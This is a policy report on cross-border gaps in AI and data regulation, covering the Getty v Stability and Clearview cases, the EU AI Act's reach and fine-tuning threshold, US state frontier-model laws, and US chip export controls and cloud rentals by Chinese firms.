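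Stability was a London company, but it had trained the model on rented servers abroad. It may not have done this to avoid British law, since developers often rent whichever large cluster is available. The court never ruled that training the model abroad was lawful. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that the judge, Joanna Smith, had wording added to a later order to make clear that she had not decided the training claim.

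Getty's remaining copyright claim was about importing the model, Stable Diffusion. British law forbids importing an "infringing copy", such as a pirated DVD, if the importer knows or has reason to believe that it is one. An imported article can qualify if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright, even if making it abroad was legal. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion qualified because making it in Britain would have meant copying Getty's photographs there.

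Smith rejected this argument on 4 November 2025. Wilkins's *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* (2025) describes her ruling as the first British court decision on generative AI and copyright. Latham & Watkins' *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025) explains that Smith agreed with Getty that an "article" can be intangible, so the rule isn't limited to physical goods such as DVDs. But she found that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy, because they did not contain or store any of the photographs.

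If that ruling stands, a British company can have photographs copied in a country with weaker copyright law and then bring the trained model home. The gap may be narrower for models that memorise their training data. A week after Smith's decision, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of German song lyrics, which users could retrieve with simple requests. A British court might also treat such a model as an infringing copy.

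Smith gave Getty permission to appeal because the question had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software (Tobitt, 2025). Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending.

Getty won a small part of the case under trade mark law, because some early versions of the model had produced images with Getty watermarks. The location of the training didn't matter for that claim, since the marks appeared on images generated for users in Britain. Getty has also sued Stability in the United States, where the dispute is likely to depend on fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Moving the training therefore only changed which country's copyright law applied to it.

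### Clearview's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, whose software the Leander police used on behalf of the Austin police, is an example of a foreign company that is covered by a law but has no office or assets in that law's jurisdiction. The Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) explains that Clearview saves related data with each picture it scrapes and turns the face into a set of numbers that clients can search. The people pictured include many Europeans, who never agreed to this.

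Five European regulators have fined Clearview.

| Country | Date | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million |

They also told it to stop collecting their residents' faces or to delete the ones it had. Clearview says it has no office or customers in the EU and that the GDPR doesn't apply to it. There is no sign it has paid any of these fines. American courts generally refuse to enforce other governments' penalties, so European regulators have no easy way to collect. The British regulator put Clearview's database at more than 20 billion images in 2022. Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří* puts it at 60 billion by 2026 and says the case is turning out badly as a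 test of GDPR enforcement.

Regulators have had more success with Clearview's potential customers. In 2021, Sweden's privacy authority fined the Swedish police about €250,000 because officers had used Clearview without authorisation. The Dutch regulator warned organisations in the Netherlands that they could face heavy fines for using it. European law has therefore helped keep Clearview out of the European market, but the company has still collected European faces for its database.

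Clearview did contest the British fine, and the case has become the main test of how far the GDPR reaches, since Britain kept a version of that law after leaving the EU. In October 2023 a tribunal ruled that the regulator had no power to issue the fine. 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* says the tribunal accepted that Clearview's activities fell within the law's territorial scope, but not that they were the kind of activity the law regulates. DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview* (2025) explains that the tribunal ruled this way because Clearview served only police and security agencies outside Britain and the EU, and their contractors. On this view, a private company could escape British privacy law by serving only foreign governments.

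The Upper Tribunal overturned that decision in October 2025. It held that the exclusion covers only activities that EU member states have kept under their own control, and does not cover a private company merely because its clients are foreign states. The GDPR applies to companies outside the EU if they monitor the behaviour of people inside it, and the British version works the same way. Clearview said it did no monitoring. The tribunal held that monitoring can include automatically collecting and sorting data for someone else to use later, without any person watching. It also held that the law covers a company whose work relates to monitoring done by its clients.

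The tribunal sent the case back for a decision on whether Clearview had broken the law, but in December 2025 it let the company appeal first (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025). The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. The campaign group Privacy International argued that only governments can claim the protection given to states (Rijo, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, 2026). Clearview again denied monitoring anyone and said that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, 2026). The court had not published a judgment by early December 2026.

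Even if the regulator wins, it will have to collect the money from a company in the United States. Campaigners have therefore turned to criminal law, which can put pressure on managers personally. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its executives. Austrian law allows prison sentences for some privacy offences, and an executive facing charges might have to avoid travelling to Europe. But prosecutors decide whether to bring charges.

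Americans have gotten much more from Clearview. A 2022 settlement under Illinois's biometric privacy law limited its sales, and in March 2025 a federal judge approved another settlement that promised the people suing a 23 percent stake in the company. Those courts had power over Clearview's business, its shares and its customers.

### What the EU AI Act covers abroad

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 (European Commission, 2025). Article 2 covers anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based. The same rule applies to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and include the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Act also covers companies outside the EU that supply or use an AI system if its output is used in the EU.

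Recital 22, part of the Act's preamble, explains the second rule with a case of outsourcing. For example, a Dutch employer might send job applications to a contractor in India, which ranks the applicants with AI software that nobody sells in Europe and sends back the ranking. The Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use. Without the rule on outputs, the employer could benefit from the software while the contractor and the software's maker avoided the Act's duties. With the rule, the contractor and the maker can both fall under the Act because the employer uses the ranking in the Netherlands.

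The recital describes output that is "intended to be used" in the EU, while Article 2 requires only that the output is used there. The difference could matter to a software maker that did not know its Indian customer was working for a Dutch employer. The rule on outputs also applies to AI systems but not directly to the general-purpose models inside them. The duties for those models begin when a provider puts them on the EU market, so a developer that trains a model abroad and uses it only for its own work there can avoid those duties.

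Recital 106 addresses the kind of copyright gap that Getty encountered in Britain. Companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including by respecting owners' opt-outs from data mining. According to the recital, this duty applies wherever the model was trained, so that no company gains an advantage from lower standards elsewhere. A developer that trained in Virginia therefore can't answer the Commission just by saying the copying was legal there.

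Recital 106 has two weaknesses. First, recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties themselves, so a developer could argue that EU copyright law doesn't apply to copies made in Virginia. Second, the binding duty is to have a copyright policy, and the Commission enforces it, so a photographer can't use it to claim damages for each copied picture.

Foreign providers of general-purpose models must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU to keep the model's technical documents and answer the Commission's questions. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the Commission. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* describes exemptions for models under free and open-source licences, but these exemptions don't cover the most powerful models or those whose developers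 charge for commercial use.

A representative gives regulators someone to contact, but there may still be no money for them to seize. The GDPR has a similar requirement to appoint one, which Clearview ignored. The AI Act is likely to work better against companies that want European customers, because the Commission can order them to withdraw a model from the market. The Commission would face the same problem as the privacy regulators if a company had no European business.

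Bans on certain uses of AI have applied since February 2025, and the duties for new general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models for only four months, since August 2026. Most of the high-risk rules, including those on recruitment, were originally due to apply that same month, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. The rule on outsourced work in Recital 22 matters most for high-risk systems, so there is little evidence yet on whether it works.

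### Fine-tuning just below one-third

A company that fine-tunes someone else's general-purpose model could become a provider with its own duties, but the European Commission decided that this should happen only in exceptional cases. Under the test in its *General FAQ*, a company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than one-third of the compute used to train the original model.

Suppose the original developer used 3 × 10^24 calculations (a 3 followed by 24 zeros) to train a model, which puts the one-third threshold at 10^24. A company in Lyon fine-tunes the model with 9 × 10^23 calculations, or 30 percent of the original amount. This would take 26 days on 1,000 chips that each manage 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second. That is a large project for most companies, but it is below the threshold, so the Lyon company doesn't become a provider of the model. It doesn't have to publish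 a summary of the data it added or adopt a copyright policy for it.

If it trained for 33 days instead, the company would cross the line. Even then, its duties would cover only the modification, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). If the original developer has not published how much compute it used, the Commission sets the line at a third of 10^25 calculations for the most powerful models and a third of 10^23 for others.

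Under the test, according to Orrick, fine-tuning by the original developer or on its behalf never creates a new model. A developer therefore can't shift responsibility for the result by paying a contractor to do the final stage of training.

Independent companies can more easily stay below the one-third threshold. If a second company modifies the Lyon model using another 30 percent of the original compute, the two have together used 60 percent, but neither has crossed the threshold alone. The second company's threshold may even be higher, if the Commission measures its modification against all the compute already used to make the Lyon model. PPC Land describes the one-third figure as an "indicative criterion", which leaves the Commission some room to treat an obvious split as a single project.

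Compute is also an imperfect measure of how much a model has changed. The Chinese company DeepSeek turned its V3 model into R1, which was much better at mathematics and programming, with about 5 percent of the chip time it had used to train V3. An independent company that did the same would have been far below the one-third threshold. The Commission accepted this sort of gap to spare the thousands of businesses that make ordinary adaptations, but the test is a poor way to catch someone who uses a small amount of training to make a model more dangerous.

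### Affiliates in California and New York

Two American states have laws for developers of the most powerful models. California's *SB 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk.

Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and put the heaviest duties on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York had originally planned to define large developers by what they spent on compute, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The sponsors of California's bill raised its revenue threshold from $100 million in response to opposition, according to the California State Assembly's analysis.

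A company could try to avoid a revenue test by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. Both states prevent this by adding up the revenue of a developer and its *affiliates*, meaning any companies that control it, are controlled by it or share an owner with it. If Northlake earns $3 billion a year and owns a laboratory with no revenue, the laboratory counts as a large developer. Adding holding companies between them makes no difference, because the definition covers indirect control.

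Northlake could instead sell the laboratory to many separate investors, none of whom would control it. The laboratory's status would then depend on its own revenue. If it had earned $200 million the year before, it would still have to publish basic information about new models and report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. But it would not have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, or send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The bill that amended the RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) also applies its main penalties only to large developers, so a smaller one might face little punishment for failing to report an incident.

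Northlake might also keep 40 percent of the laboratory and sign a contract to buy most of its work. Neither law specifies what percentage amounts to control, so the state would have to argue that Northlake still ran the laboratory in practice. But if Northlake paid the laboratory more than $500 million a year under the contract, the laboratory would count as large on its own revenue, which would defeat the purpose.

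New York is better placed to notice such an arrangement. Large developers there must file a statement of who owns them, and file again when a model changes owners. Private companies must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that California has no such requirement.

Both states count later fine-tuning towards the 10^26 threshold. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 calculations and then fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies. This is stricter than the European test, under which an outside company could add the same amount without becoming a provider.

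The rules are less clear when two companies share the work. Both laws define a developer by the computing power that "the person has used" or intends to use. If Northlake does the first stage and a sister company does the second, each could argue that it never reached 10^26 itself. The affiliate clause doesn't settle this, because it adds up revenue, not compute. New York's law handles this better because its definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert". California's definitions have no such phrase, so the state's lawyers would have to argue that the company that finished the model is responsible for the total.

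New York also dropped a rule that would have covered some smaller models. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, which can pass on much of a large model's ability at far lower cost. According to JD Supra, the original RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million to make. The final version does not, so a company can distil a capable model with fewer than 10^26 calculations and stay outside both laws.

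Moving training abroad is less useful. New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, so a developer that trains in another country but serves customers there is still covered. California's law has no explicit territorial limit, and Morrison Foerster thinks it may apply to developers outside the state. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires state officials to review the law's main definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. They can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

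### Staying out of Europe

Some companies have responded to European rules by keeping products out of Europe. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features from the EU because of the bloc's competition rules for large technology companies. It released them there the following spring. In July 2024 Meta said it would not offer its next models that could handle images in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. (Meta later also refused to sign the Commission's code of practice for general-purpose models, but the code is voluntary and a company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act.)

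Withholding a product is lawful, and in one sense it shows that the rules are effective, since a company that could easily evade them would have no reason to stay away. Europeans avoid the product's risks but also miss its benefits. Companies have a motive to blame regulation, because complaints from disappointed customers may persuade lawmakers to relax it. Apple's delay lasted less than a year, which suggests that some of these announcements are partly a negotiating tactic.

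Meta's withdrawal was also incomplete. Its licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, gives no rights to people who live in the EU or to companies with their main place of business there. But this restriction doesn't apply to people who use a product containing the model, so an American company can build Llama 4 into an app and offer the app in Paris. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that brings a model into the EU counts as the provider responsible for it if the developer has clearly excluded the EU, including the model's use inside other companies' products there. The exception in Meta's licence makes it harder to argue that Meta has done this, so Meta might remain responsible for Llama 4 in the EU.

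## The first AI chip rules and the cloud gap, 2022 to January 2025

In October 2022 the United States began to require a licence for sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, and it planned to refuse most applications. The requirement depended on where the chip was going, which left two gaps. A Chinese company's subsidiary in another country could buy the chips, and a company in China could rent them remotely. BIS dealt with the first gap a year later. The second was harder to deal with because renting a chip remotely doesn't involve sending it to China, which is what the rule covered.

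### What the October 2022 rule covered

Many earlier controls applied only if the seller knew about a forbidden use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) explains that China's policy of merging civilian and military research had weakened these controls by making it hard to tell which goods were for weapons. The new rule required a licence for any buyer in China.

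A chip needed a licence if it met two conditions. First, it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, which matters because training a large model spreads the work over thousands of chips. Second, its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it was processing, came to at least 4,800. Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, so the multiplication puts their speeds on a common scale. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

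Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training AI, exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second and scored 4,992 for processing performance. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. Selling it was lawful, which shows how little a seller may have to change to get below a published limit.

The rule did not stop a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore from buying A100s to use there, unless the subsidiary was on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) later cited credible reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in various countries. Companies in China could also rent the use of such chips, because BIS had held since 2009 that a firm supplying computing power over a network is not exporting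 the computer.

### iFlytek, SenseTime and ByteDance

The *Financial Times* reported the first cases in March 2023. iFlytek, a partly state-owned voice-recognition company, had been on the Entity List since 2019 over the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. According to *Restricted Chips Slip Through*, a summary of the newspaper's report, several employees said that iFlytek paid other firms for access to A100s. CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls* notes that renting cloud services required no licence, so the rental was lawful even though iFlytek could not have bought the chips. AI-Galaxy, a Shanghai cloud firm, also acted lawfully when it stocked up on A100s before the ban and rented them out at $10 an hour for eight.

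The case of SenseTime, a facial recognition company also listed in 2019, is less clear. It bought hardware through subsidiaries that were not on the list, and said it complied with trade rules. At the time, a listing did not automatically cover separate subsidiaries, so such a purchase could be lawful if the subsidiary was the real user, but not if the seller knew the goods were for SenseTime. Slashdot's *Chinese AI Groups Use Cloud Services To Evade US Chip Export Controls* quotes the newspaper's opening paragraphs, which describe chip purchases through subsidiaries in China. Any A100s exported to those subsidiaries after October 2022 would have needed a licence, regardless of who owned the subsidiaries.

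American cloud firms rented chips to Chinese customers as well. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Google and Microsoft were offering Chinese companies Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, as were many smaller providers in the United States, Europe and Asia. In 2024 The Information reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was renting Nvidia's best chips from Oracle inside the United States. China Telecom, a state-owned carrier, had sought a similar deal. Alibaba and Tencent had talked to Nvidia about getting chips for their own data centres in the United States.

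These arrangements were lawful, and the American ones didn't involve exporting a chip. Two small American cloud firms still turned down ByteDance and China Telecom because the deals "seemed to go against the spirit of U.S. chip restrictions", according to Engadget's *TikTok's AI efforts reportedly exploit loopholes to use premium NVIDIA chips*. The refusals made little difference to ByteDance because it needed only one willing supplier.

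Some rentals were too small to matter for national security. A Reuters investigation carried by Asia Financial found that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon cloud account with access to A100s and their faster successor, the H100. The university went through an intermediary, Yunda Technology. At AI-Galaxy's price, that sum would buy about 22,400 hours on a single A100. Training DeepSeek's V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours, more than a hundred times as many. A ban on all renting would have stopped the university's project as well as ByteDance's.

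### The headquarters test

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) revised the chip rule in October 2023, and the changes took effect that November. A company anywhere in the world now needed a licence to receive the chips if it or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and BIS presumed it would refuse these applications. The revision also required licences for exports to many other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but BIS presumed it would approve applications for buyers there without such a parent.

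Suppose Northlake is a Shanghai company and Southlake is its subsidiary in Singapore. In early 2023 Southlake could order A100s without a licence. From November it needed one because its ultimate parent was in China, and putting a Luxembourg holding company between them would not have changed that. But an independent Singaporean cloud firm could still buy the chips without a licence and rent them to Southlake. The licence requirement depends on who receives the chips, which here is the cloud firm, while Southlake receives only the results of its calculations.

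BIS knew about this gap, and asked the public for comments on it when it issued the revised rule. It closed the gap Nvidia had used by dropping the data-transfer test, so the A800 now needed a licence. It also gave the speed measure a name, *total processing performance* (TPP), and a simpler formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies by 2 because manufacturers count each step as two operations. The H100 can perform about 494.5 trillion of these steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or about 15,800.

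The strictest controls cover data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. To stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones, they also cover chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a *performance density* of at least 5.92. Density is roughly the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 is covered if its area is 300 square millimetres (a density of 6.7) but not if its area is 800 (a density of 2.5). A second band of controls starts at a TPP of 2,400 for less dense chips. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, had a TPP of about 2,370, just below that threshold.

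### The case for checking cloud customers

A bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have prohibited companies from helping anyone in China or Macau to use controlled chips remotely. CSIS preferred requiring licences for selected customers, because BIS already had a process for that, but warned that companies would change their names to stay off the list. Requiring licences for particular uses, such as facial recognition, would depend on customers telling the truth about their plans.

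In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, published that October, Egan and Heim argued against a general ban. The United States can't recall an exported chip, but a cloud firm can end a rental at any time and always knows how much compute each customer is using. A ban would also encourage Chinese companies to develop their own chips or find other suppliers. Egan and Heim wanted the government to find out who was renting large amounts of compute and then restrict the dangerous cases.

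They suggested starting the checks at about the amount of compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which had cost an estimated $50 million. Cloud firms already record chip types and hours for billing. If a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days, the provider can calculate, without looking at the customer's data, that the chips could perform at most about 2.6 × 10^25 operations on 16-bit numbers. Under the proposal, the provider would watch customers more closely at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. Before a customer crossed the threshold, the provider would have to verify the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, ask what the compute was for, and look into any subletting. The provider would report high-risk customers to the government.

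Egan and Heim also proposed that BIS require a licence to supply companies on the Entity List with compute above the threshold. If providers only had to identify their customers, one could have confirmed that its customer was iFlytek and kept renting to it.

Egan and Heim expected customers to try *structuring*. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers split their deposits into smaller ones. An AI developer could likewise divide a project among several cloud firms. Egan and Heim suggested that providers compare customers using cryptography that reveals only the matches, though the providers would need assurance that this didn't break competition law. Splitting a large training run is also harder than splitting a deposit, because the chips work best close together with very fast connections.

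Shell companies are a more serious problem. Egan and Heim hoped that the new American register of company owners would help, but the Treasury later exempted most companies from it. Egan and Heim also stressed penalties and suggested government spot checks, which are feasible if only a few dozen customers rent on this scale. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reports rose sharply.

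### The January 2024 proposal

The Commerce Department was already working on customer checks, though the original aim was to counter foreign hackers who rent American servers. President Trump had used emergency economic powers against them in the White House's *Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency*, an order he signed on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 told the department to also require reports on foreign customers' training runs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined both in one proposed rule.

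The proposal covered American providers of *infrastructure as a service*, meaning rented servers, storage and networks on which customers run their own software. Providers would have to verify the identity of every foreign customer and of the customer's beneficial owners, defined as people with substantial control or at least 25 percent of the shares. The proposal set no minimum purchase, so providers would have to check a student in Nairobi renting a small web server as well as ByteDance.

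Providers would also have to tell the department when a foreign customer used their services to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department was to define such models later, but Biden's order provisionally counted any model trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. Reaching that capacity takes about 100,000 H100s using 16-bit numbers, or half as many using 8-bit numbers. Very few clusters that large existed in 2024, so providers would have had almost nothing to report at first if the department had kept the provisional definition.

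Under the proposal, an American cloud company that sold capacity to a foreign reseller would have had to make sure that the reseller checked its own customers and reported their training runs. It would also have had to drop any reseller that refused. This could have covered an intermediary like Yunda Technology, but it did not cover a foreign cloud company with its own Nvidia servers.

The proposal also did not prohibit Chinese companies from renting computing power. It would have let the department restrict accounts linked to malicious cyber activity, but otherwise only collect information. Officials would have learned from an Oracle report that ByteDance was training a large model in the United States, but they would have needed another rule to stop it.

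### Objections to the proposal

The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, had "grave concerns" about the effect on businesses and on privacy-conscious users around the world. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the technology think tank ITIF supported the goal of keeping hackers off American servers but said flaws in the proposed measures would make them ineffective.

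Egan and Heim's scheme avoids much of the privacy objection because it affects only a few very large customers and relies on billing records. The objection still applies to the department's proposal, which would have made providers collect personal details from foreigners renting even a single server. Egan and Heim had suggested light checks for everyone and thorough ones above the threshold. A rule limited to large AI clusters would have avoided most of the privacy problem, but it would have done little about hackers, who seldom need that much computing power.

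In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Georgetown University researchers Feldgoise and Dohmen called the identity checks an important step despite their limitations, but advised BIS to postpone the reports on AI training until allies adopted matching rules. Otherwise, a customer who wanted to avoid a report could move to a provider in another country, as depositors had moved their money to tax havens without treaties.

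The department appears never to have finished the rule. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) lists no final version. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which removed the instruction behind the training reports. His own 2021 order to write a rule on identity checks survived, but that order alone doesn't require cloud firms to check anyone.

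### A licence for the whole world

In its last week, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the most complete attempt so far to deal with subsidiaries, cloud rentals and finished models together. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, but the Trump administration abandoned it two days before that date. The rule never took practical effect, so there is no evidence of whether it would have worked.

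Earlier rules had tried to keep even small numbers of chips from a few countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security now wanted to control where anyone built clusters large enough to train the most advanced models. It gave three reasons:

- Any export of advanced models, or of the means to make them, raises the risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer is an ally.
- The world can't get the full benefit of AI unless trustworthy foreign organisations can obtain chips.
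- American companies may need to build large clusters abroad to keep their lead.

The rule therefore required a licence to export the most advanced chips to any country, but relaxed the requirement depending on where the buyer was located and headquartered.

| Buyer | Treatment |
| --- | --- |
| Based and headquartered in the United States or one of 18 favoured places, such as Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No licence, if the buyer signs a certification |
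| Most other countries | Small orders without a licence, and larger ones up to a national cap |
| Based or headquartered in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau | Presumption of refusal, as before |

BIS set the limits in total processing performance (TPP). A buyer in the middle group could receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, equal to about 1,700 H100s. Each country in the group could receive 790 million TPP in total under ordinary licences from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A government could double its country's cap by promising to protect the chips.

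A data-centre operator from the middle group that passed a security review could install the equivalent of 40,000 H100s in a country at the start of 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027, without counting towards the country's cap. BIS designed these allowances to stay about a year behind the largest clusters. Operators from the United States and the favoured places could apply for a single approval to build almost anywhere. They had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in those places and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside them. American operators also had to keep at least half in the United States.

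The caps were less restrictive than they may sound. A country that put 50,000 H100s in one cluster could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 58 days, assuming each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Few developers had used that much computation to train a model by January 2025. The caps would have become more restrictive over the next two years as leading developers moved to larger clusters.

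### Rented chips and model weights under the rule

To get chips under the rule, buyers in the favoured places also had to certify that they would not, without permission, rent anyone based or headquartered elsewhere enough compute to train a closed model using 10^26 operations. BIS still did not treat the rental as an export, but this requirement gave it leverage over foreign cloud firms that wanted more chips.

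The threshold was high, though. DeepSeek trained V3 with roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, so a Chinese company could have rented enough compute for a run 30 times as large without its cloud provider breaking the promise. The condition protected the American lead in the largest training runs but left most of the cloud gap open.

BIS also controlled the weights of the largest models for the first time. Exporting the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10^26 operations would require a licence, with exceptions for trusted destinations that met security conditions. BIS reasoned that a thief who copies the weights once can send them anywhere, and that whoever gets them can more easily remove the developer's safeguards. The control extended to models trained abroad on chips subject to US export law, much as the foreign direct product rule covers foreign-made chips.

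Published weights were exempt, and so was any closed model less capable than the best published one, since nobody would need to steal it. A company could also fine-tune a published model without a licence, as long as the extra training used no more than 25 percent of the total training operations or 2 × 10^25 operations, whichever was higher.

The control on weights partly addressed the ByteDance case. A Chinese company could still have trained a very large model at Oracle, but it would have needed a licence to export the weights to China. BIS warned American cloud firms that training such a model for a customer headquartered outside the favoured places was a red flag, and that the firms might be helping to break the law if the customer exported it. The Chinese company could still have left the model in the United States and used it from China, because the rule put no new restrictions on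 using models over the network.

### Objections from chipmakers and the middle tier

Nvidia attacked the rule on the day the administration announced it. Ned Finkle, a vice-president, complained that officials had drafted it in secret and that it would control technology already found in ordinary gaming computers. Nvidia had a commercial interest in opposing the rule, since the caps limited its sales in most of the world.

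The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for almost all of the American chip industry's revenue, made more detailed criticisms. It objected that India and Luxembourg had the same cap. It also warned that one large cloud firm could use up a country's whole allowance, so companies would try to shut out rivals by applying early and asking for more than they needed. Some members' chips had become almost four times as powerful in two years, so a fixed limit in TPP would soon allow very few of them. The association also said that the separate rule on foundries would make officials count the same silicon repeatedly as it moved between countries for manufacture and packaging.

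It also objected to the choice of favoured countries. Nineteen NATO members, including Poland and Czechia, were in the middle group (the association said more than 20). The rule put ten EU member states in the top group and 17 in the middle, although goods move freely between them. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said on the day of the announcement that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. BIS had chosen countries partly for their safeguards against diversion but did not explain what Poland lacked.

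The association's most important argument was that restrictions would push customers towards Chinese suppliers such as Huawei and Alibaba, which were already expanding abroad. The earlier history of export controls suggests this was a real long-term risk, but Huawei had little to sell those customers at the time. In June 2025 the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most or all of them would go to companies in China. Even if Huawei had exported every chip, the total would have equalled only four countries' caps by number of chips, and fewer than four by computing power.

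## Renting chips and training abroad, May 2025 to October 2026

On 13 May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told its enforcement staff not to apply the AI Diffusion Rule. It said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with the dozens of countries it placed in a second tier. BIS promised a replacement, but the rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until the agency repealed it in November 2026, according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

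The decision greatly loosened the controls on chip rental. Malaysia no longer faced a cap on chip imports, and cloud firms in the favoured countries no longer had to promise to stop Chinese customers from doing the largest training runs. A Chinese company that trained a very large closed model abroad could also bring the weights home without the licence the rule would have required.

BIS issued three pieces of guidance the same day. One warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break US law, because Huawei had probably obtained them in violation of American controls. Another listed signs that a buyer might divert chips. Under the third, which covered cloud firms, a supplier might need a licence to send chips to a foreign data centre if it knew the data centre would train models for a company headquartered in China and knew the models were for military intelligence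 or weapons of mass destruction. The guidance did not require a licence if, for example, the supplier knew only that ByteDance would use the chips to train a chatbot.

### How a rental works

The headquarters test stops Chinese subsidiaries from buying the chips, so they belong to a company with no Chinese parent. TechSpot describes Chinese laboratories leasing capacity from companies of this kind in Southeast Asia, which own and run the data centres. A data-centre executive in Singapore called the arrangement "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted the latest hardware and to obey the rules.

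The customer signs a contract for a set amount of computing power. In Southeast Asia such contracts often last five to seven years, according to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026). The name on the contract may not be the real customer's. Alibaba uses chips in Malaysia that belong to Megaspeed, a Singaporean firm. The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* reports that Alibaba does this through a Singaporean shell company, which it ultimately owns through a company in the Cayman Islands.

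The customer then sends its training data to the data centre, usually over the internet, though carrying very large datasets by hand can be quicker. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March, each carrying 15 hard drives in a suitcase. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips there.

After training, the chips and most of the data stay abroad. The company needs only the weights, which are much smaller than the data and which it can send to China on a drive or over the network. It can then run the model on whatever chips it has there.

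### The main cases

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, in an Indonesian data centre to train AI for finance and science, Tan reports. Tencent gained access to 15,000 Blackwell B200 chips through a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider in late 2025. ByteDance had leased H100s from a firm called Aolani in Malaysia since February 2025, and in March 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 B200s through the same firm. TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* notes that ByteDance was also spending more on chips elsewhere.

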